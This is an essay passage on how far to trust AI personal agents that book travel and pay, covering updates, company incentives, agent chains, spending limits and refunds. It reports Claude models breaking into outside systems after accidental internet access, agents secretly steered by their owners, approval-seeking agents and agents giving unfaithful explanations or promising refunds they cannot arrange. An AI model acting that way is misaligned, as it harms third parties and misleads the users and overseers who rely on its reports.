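The break-even rule gives the chance of success that the traveller needs before handing over the card, but the traveller still has to estimate the agent's actual chance. People can now face this problem in practice. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, OpenAI launched personal AI agents called dots in September 2026 that can make travel arrangements. In November, OpenAI gave them a way to pay.

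The traveller should aim for calibrated trust, which means trusting the other party as far as it is trustworthy for the task. But it isn't obvious who or what the other party is. A dot is a particular version of a model with a set of tools and permissions. A company runs it, and it may call on other agents.

### What the traveller is trusting

Suppose the traveller asks a dot to book a trip in May and it books one in June. The model may have misread the request, or an update the night before may have changed how it handles dates. A connected calendar may have supplied the wrong month. The company may have set the dot to favour an airline that had seats only in June. Or the dot may have passed the job to another firm's agent, which made the mistake. The traveller sees the same wrong ticket in every case, but disconnecting the calendar would fix only one of these problems.

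The traveller has most control over the tools and permissions. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that a dot has its own computer and whatever apps they connect, and that they can choose what it does on its own, review its work and pause it at any time. The same model can therefore deserve more trust in one set-up than in another. A misread date wastes a few minutes if the model can only read a calendar, but costs $400 if it can also make payments.

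Nobody can check everything else directly. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, explained why in a 1984 lecture. A compiler is a program that turns the source code people write into code a computer can run. Thompson altered one so that whenever it compiled the login program, it added a secret way in. Whenever it compiled a new copy of itself, it added both alterations again. Anyone could then read both programs' source code line by line and find nothing wrong. "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software," Thompson suggested.

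David Wheeler later showed how to detect this trick. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. If the two are identical bit for bit, the suspect compiler matches its source code. The test requires source code that describes what the program does, but an AI model's behaviour depends on numbers set during training, which nobody can yet read like a program.

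Thompson's advice is also less helpful for AI models than for ordinary software. An honest programmer knows whether their login program has a secret way in, while an honest model developer can report test results but may not know what the model will do in a situation that nobody tested. Trusting the developers is therefore no substitute for evidence about the model.

### The company behind the agent

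In his 2023 talk *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier warns that people will treat AI systems as friends when they are services. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which depends on someone's intentions, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably. For example, you might trust a friend to take a package across town because morals and reputation keep them honest, or pay the post office to do it because laws and security technology make the service reliable.

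Schneier expects AI to make the two harder to tell apart, because an assistant talks like a person and may know its user's moods and plans. The company that owns the assistant can profit from the confusion. If the assistant recommends a hotel, the user can't easily tell whether the hotel is the best choice or has paid the company a kickback. Schneier calls such systems "double agents". The danger is realistic, since none of the analysts in Anthropic's trial suspected that anyone had set their agent's views in advance.

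But friend and service aren't the only options. Schneier himself proposes giving those who control AI the kind of legal duty that doctors, lawyers and accountants have, to act in their clients' best interests. A lawyer needn't be a client's friend to owe this duty, and one who takes money from the other side has done something worse than provide an unreliable service. The traveller should therefore compare a dot to a travel agency, rather than to a friend or the post office, and ask what the company behind it owes its customers.

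The company's interests can also justify distrust of a system that passes every test. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, imagine a program that estimates people's risk of illness. If an insurer uses it to set premiums, customers have reason to distrust it even if independent agencies have certified it, because the insurer gains when the program overestimates their risk. They might reasonably trust the same program if their doctor used it to decide which tests to offer.

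Paaßen and colleagues add that people can trust and distrust a system at the same time. For instance, the traveller might trust an agent to list every flight on a given day but not to choose between an airline that pays the agent's owner and one that doesn't. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that OpenAI isn't taking a cut of purchases for now. If it started to, the traveller would have a new reason to check a dot's recommendations, even if the model stayed the same.

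### After an update

Grodzinsky and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that people usually change gradually, whereas software can change abruptly, even several times during one conversation. If many people trust a program and nobody tells them it has changed, they will keep relying on what they learned about the old version. At some point the program has changed so much that its history is no longer a reason to trust it, but users may be unable to tell when. Grodzinsky and colleagues therefore preferred "boringly predictable" programs, and wanted developers to be open about versions and to limit how far programs can modify themselves after release.

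That preference is hard to reconcile with personal agents, since OpenAI advertises that a dot learns how its user likes to work. Learning that the traveller prefers aisle seats is a useful change. But when agents learn from their users, two people with the same version of the model may have agents that behave differently, so one person's good experience is weaker evidence for the other.

A good record also can't rule out a deliberate change in behavior. For more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful fixes to xz, a file compression program, and built the same record an honest contributor would have. They then put a back door into a 2024 release.

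It would be excessive to discard an agent's whole record after every update. Suppose the old version got 98% of bookings right. The traveller thinks there is an 80% chance that the update made no difference to bookings and a 20% chance that it cut the success rate to 75%. The chance that the next booking will be right is then

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.934

That is above the 87% needed for a $400 trip but below the 95% needed when a mistake would cost $1,200, so the traveller could try the new version on cheaper trips first. After three correct bookings in a row, there would be about a 90% chance that the update made no difference and a 95.7% chance that the next booking would be right, which is just enough for the expensive trip.

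This assumes that the cheap trips test the same abilities as the expensive one. Booking three domestic flights well is little evidence that an agent can handle a journey with two visas and an overnight connection. In four incidents, security exercises accidentally gave Claude models access to the real internet, where they broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its pre-release tests had not shown that the models would behave this way.

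### Agents that call on other agents

To book a hotel, a traveller's AI agent may have to deal with the hotel's agent, which may use a third agent to take payment. If each agent does its part correctly 97% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the whole booking succeeds only about 91% of the time. The traveller may also know nothing about the hotel's agent or the payment agent.

Permissions shouldn't grow as agents pass a task along. An August article in Fortune (2026) describes how a payment system could keep them from growing. The company that provides the first agent keeps a signed record of what the user has allowed, and the retailer checks each purchase against it. If the agent hands part of the task to another agent, the second agent's permission must stay within the original limit and carry the same task reference. Without the shared reference, two agents that each kept to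 a $400 limit could spend $800 between them.

Spending limits don't stop AI agents from passing on bad information. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that an agent working for approval checks its work against a model of what its supervisor will accept, instead of against the task. If the supervisor is another agent that also works for approval, errors add up unnoticed along the chain.

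Lumbroso's solution is to keep reasons that people can check without trusting every agent in between. Such reasons may be legible (someone else can read them), contestable (they include what would overturn them) or verifiable (someone can check them against what the agent does). Suppose the hotel's agent tells the dot that there are no rooms under $150, and the dot tells the traveller, who has to trust them both. If the message also includes the dates and a link to the hotel's price list, the traveller can look for a cheaper room directly.

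### Compensation, prevention and trust

Besides finding out how likely an agent is to fail, people can change what happens if it does. In *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, Durante distinguishes three ways to secure another party's cooperation. Compensation gives the truster an acceptable substitute if the other party fails. Prevention uses technology to stop the failure. In trust proper, the truster depends on the other party's willingness and ability to do the task.

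Durante illustrates all three with a music producer and a band. The producer wants the band to play a certain number of concerts in a year, so she has it sign a contract that compensates her if it doesn't. She also wants one particular concert to go ahead even if the band is in no state to play, so she has it perform to a recording. But if she wants to show that the band is a great live act, neither method works, and she has to trust the musicians.

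The traveller can use all three as well. A refund compensates for a wrong booking, and a spending limit prevents the agent from buying a $900 ticket. But no limit can make the agent choose a hotel that suits a tired family with a toddler. If the traveller wants the agent to use discretion, there is still some risk that it will choose badly.

Durante argues that compensation and prevention rest on distrust and move trust elsewhere. Someone who counts on a refund trusts whoever will enforce it, and someone who counts on a spending limit trusts the software that applies it. Durante is right that trust moves, but using these methods needn't express distrust. Good friends may sign a contract when they go into business together, and a traveller may set the same limit for every agent without suspecting any of them. Limits can even make trust easier, because the traveller can let the agent choose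 a hotel without risking more than $400.

A safeguard can be widely used even if it offers neither prevention nor compensation. Since the early days of the web, site owners have used robots.txt files to ask crawlers to stay away, and a 2008 study reported 2.2 million of these files. Nothing in the files stops a crawler from ignoring the request, and the owner gets no compensation if one does.

A robots.txt request to stay off certain pages probably works best with companies that site owners can identify, because those companies have reputations to lose. Owners can check their server logs for forbidden visits, but if a crawler hides who runs it, they won't know whom to blame. So the widespread use of robots.txt shows that many owners thought it worth asking, but it doesn't show that crawlers deserved their trust.

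Companies with more at stake have chosen to block AI agents. In November 2026, United Airlines said it would stop them from booking tickets. According to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the airline thinks agents pose security risks and could violate federal rules. Constantin reports that Amazon also stops agents from buying on its platform and that other sites block them unintentionally. So when a dot recommends "the cheapest fare", the traveller should consider that it may be the cheapest only among the airlines where the dot can book.

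### Evidence that an agent deserves discretion

Refunds and limits make mistakes less harmful, but they don't show whether an agent will use its discretion well. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents should have competence, falsifiability and epistemic virtue if people are to depend on them for knowledge. The paper, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, concerns agents that pursue knowledge without sustained human input and affect what people know. A booking agent does some of this when it reports that a fare is refundable or that a hotel is quiet.

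For Marchal and colleagues, *competence* includes answering factual questions correctly, distinguishing established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, and keeping knowledge consistent as the agent learns. For example, an agent that learns there is a new pope should update what it reports about the Church's views, and a booking agent that learns an airline has moved to another terminal should allow more time for the connection.

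A competent agent must also judge its sources, including other agents. Marchal and colleagues warn that agents might create a false consensus by producing material that seems to come from several independent sources. This could also happen by accident. If three agents call a hotel quiet because they all used the same review, the traveller has only one piece of evidence.

*Falsifiability* means that people can find out when an agent's claims are wrong. On request, the agent should explain what evidence and tools it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would change its conclusion. Marchal and colleagues compare this to the methods section of a scientific paper. The explanation also has to match how the agent reached its conclusion, which is difficult because models can produce plausible explanations for conclusions they reached in some other way.

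A plausible explanation can lead people to trust an AI system when it is wrong. Lumbroso cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. In later research on language models, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

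Lumbroso therefore proposes that for every important choice, an agent should state a condition under which it would have chosen differently, in a form that someone else can test. Suppose a dot picks a $390 flight over a $340 one and says it would have picked the cheaper flight if that flight's 40-minute connection had been at least an hour. The traveller can run another search on a day when the cheaper airline offers a 70-minute connection. If the dot still picks the expensive airline and nothing else relevant has changed, its explanation was wrong or incomplete. A traveller could detect steering this way without seeing the agent's instructions.

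Lumbroso's examples of such records working well come from one person's projects and have no comparison group, as Lumbroso acknowledges. They show that an agent can give testable reasons quickly enough to be useful, but they don't show that people who ask for those reasons make better decisions. Few travellers would run a second search for every booking, though they could do so occasionally or read the results of someone else's tests.

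*Epistemic virtue* includes telling the truth, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and being ready to revise one's beliefs. Marchal and colleagues judge these virtues by behaviour, whatever the agent's internal states, so an agent can have them without the goodwill that Baier thought trust requires. Competence alone doesn't guarantee them, because the steering agent that picks the worse flight for a commission may be very good at identifying the better one.

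The best evidence that an agent is honest comes from cases where honesty goes against its owner's interests. If the best flight for the traveller also earns the owner the most, an honest agent and a dishonest one will both recommend it. The traveller learns more when the agent recommends buying directly from an airline that blocks agents, at least if the agent's owner loses a commission as a result. A thousand good bookings made when the traveller's and owner's interests matched are weak evidence of how the agent will act when those interests conflict.

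### Spending limits and approvals

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents a payment system for agents, which the company first offered to Pro subscribers in the United States. Constantin explains that users register a card and then, for every payment, see the proposed purchase, its price and the card to be charged before confirming with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token to stand in for the card, with its own number, security code and expiry date. Neither the agent nor the business sees the real card details.

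The token protects the traveller if someone steals data from the airline, but it doesn't stop a dot from booking June instead of May. The approval step prevents that mistake if the traveller reads the dates. Lumbroso points out that people can complete such a step without understanding anything about what they are approving.

Suppose the agent asks a traveller to approve each booking, and 5% of its bookings are wrong. If a mistake on a flight costs $400, the average loss is $20 per flight. A traveller who reads each request carefully and catches four mistakes in five saves an average of $16 per flight, but only 40 cents per $10 taxi ride. A traveller who has got used to tapping "approve" might catch only one mistake in ten, which saves just $2 per flight. Letting the agent pay for taxis without asking could therefore reduce the traveller's losses, if having fewer requests leads the traveller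 to read the ones for flights.

OpenAI expects users to eventually let agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Visa and OpenAI announced similar controls in June 2026, which also let users restrict which merchants an agent buys from, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

These limits prevent different problems. A limit of $400 per purchase would still let the agent make ten purchases and lose $4,000, so the traveller also needs a limit for the whole trip. Restricting merchants keeps the agent away from fraudulent sites, and restricting categories stops it from paying to join a loyalty scheme. Even with all of these limits, the agent could still spend $390 on the wrong flight.

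### Who pays for a mistake

A June article in Fortune (2026) reports that banks and retailers worry about agents that overspend or buy the wrong item. With ChatGPT Wallet, users keep their card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item. Those protections may not apply if an agent books a flight for the wrong month, because the flight itself isn't defective.

According to Global News, the Visa executive Jack Forestell said that the company would settle disputes over agents' purchases by asking, as it does for any other purchase, whether the customer really intended to buy the item and whether the merchant processed the purchase correctly. If the traveller approved a screen that showed a flight in June, the answer to both questions may be yes. The airline sold what the traveller approved, so the traveller may have no claim against it, even though the agent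 made the original mistake. Forestell added that the rules might change for some cases in which the customer and the merchant had both done their part.

The approval step could therefore make a mistake less likely but harder to recover from. Suppose careful reading at this step cuts the chance of a mistake from 5% to 1%, but the step also loses the traveller a $350 refund on a $400 mistake. The average loss rises from 0.05 × $50 = $2.50 to 0.01 × $400 = $4. If there would have been no refund anyway, the approval step cuts the average loss from $20 to $4.

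Before handing over the card, the traveller should therefore find out whether the company behind the agent will pay for the agent's mistakes, and whether approving a purchase changes that. Giving the dates in writing also helps, because the original request shows that the agent got them wrong, while a record of the approval shows only what the traveller accepted. The agent's promise to arrange a refund isn't enough, since agents sometimes promise things they aren't set up to do. A confirmation from the airline is much better evidence.

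### What each account of trust recommends

Much of this advice holds whatever trust is, but the four main accounts of trust sometimes lead to different advice. The table compares the risk, goodwill and commitment accounts with Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude.

| Decision | Risk | Goodwill | Commitment | Unquestioning | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to trust | Anything with good enough odds | People at the company who care about customers; only rely on the agent | Whoever has undertaken to get the booking right, usually the company | The agent itself, once there is no good reason to keep checking | A friendly manner is not enough |
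| Whether to approve each purchase | When the check saves more than it costs | When useful, since checking can't insult the agent | When useful, if approval doesn't cancel the company's duty to pay | Less often over time, since approving keeps the question open | Approve expensive purchases at first |
| Whether to use an agent whose owner takes commission | Yes, if its results are good enough after any steering | Rely on it at most, if the owner puts commission first | Trust the owner only if it has undertaken to put customers first | Keep questioning its choice of airline | Find out how the owner makes money |
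| What to do after an update | Estimate the odds again | Ask whether the owner still cares about customers | Check that the owner's undertakings still apply | Start checking again until new trials settle the question | Try cheap trips first |
| What to do after a wrong booking | Lower the estimate and compare other agents | Ask whether someone was careless | Claim a refund from whoever undertook to get it right | Go back to checking dates | Find out which part failed |

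The disagreements affect the choice of agent less than one might expect. Suppose agent A gets 99% of bookings right, but its owner accepts no responsibility for mistakes. Agent B gets 93% right, and its owner refunds mistakes. The traveller gains $60 from a good booking. A bad one costs $400 with A, but only $50 in time and trouble with B. A is therefore worth 0.99 × 60 − 0.01 × 400 = $55.40 per booking and B is worth 0.93 × 60 − 0.07 × 50 = $52.30, so the risk account favours A.

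On the commitment account, the traveller can trust only B's owner. They can still use A, but they would only be relying on it, and would have nobody to hold to a promise if it failed. The traveller should choose B if they would pay more than $3.10 per booking to have someone answer for mistakes. Otherwise, they can choose A and still accept the commitment account.

The accounts differ more on when to stop checking. On the risk account, the traveller should check whenever the expected saving is worth the effort, however long the agent's record is. On Nguyen's account, someone who keeps asking whether to check doesn't yet fully trust the agent, and misses part of what makes trust useful. But a traveller who never reconsiders whether to check could miss an update or a new commission.

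The traveller can avoid most of this conflict by deciding in advance what would make them start checking the agent again. Reasons could include an update, a change in how the company makes money, a much more expensive trip or a single wrong booking. Otherwise, the traveller can let the agent book without checking, much as Nguyen's climber relies on a rope that shows no cuts.
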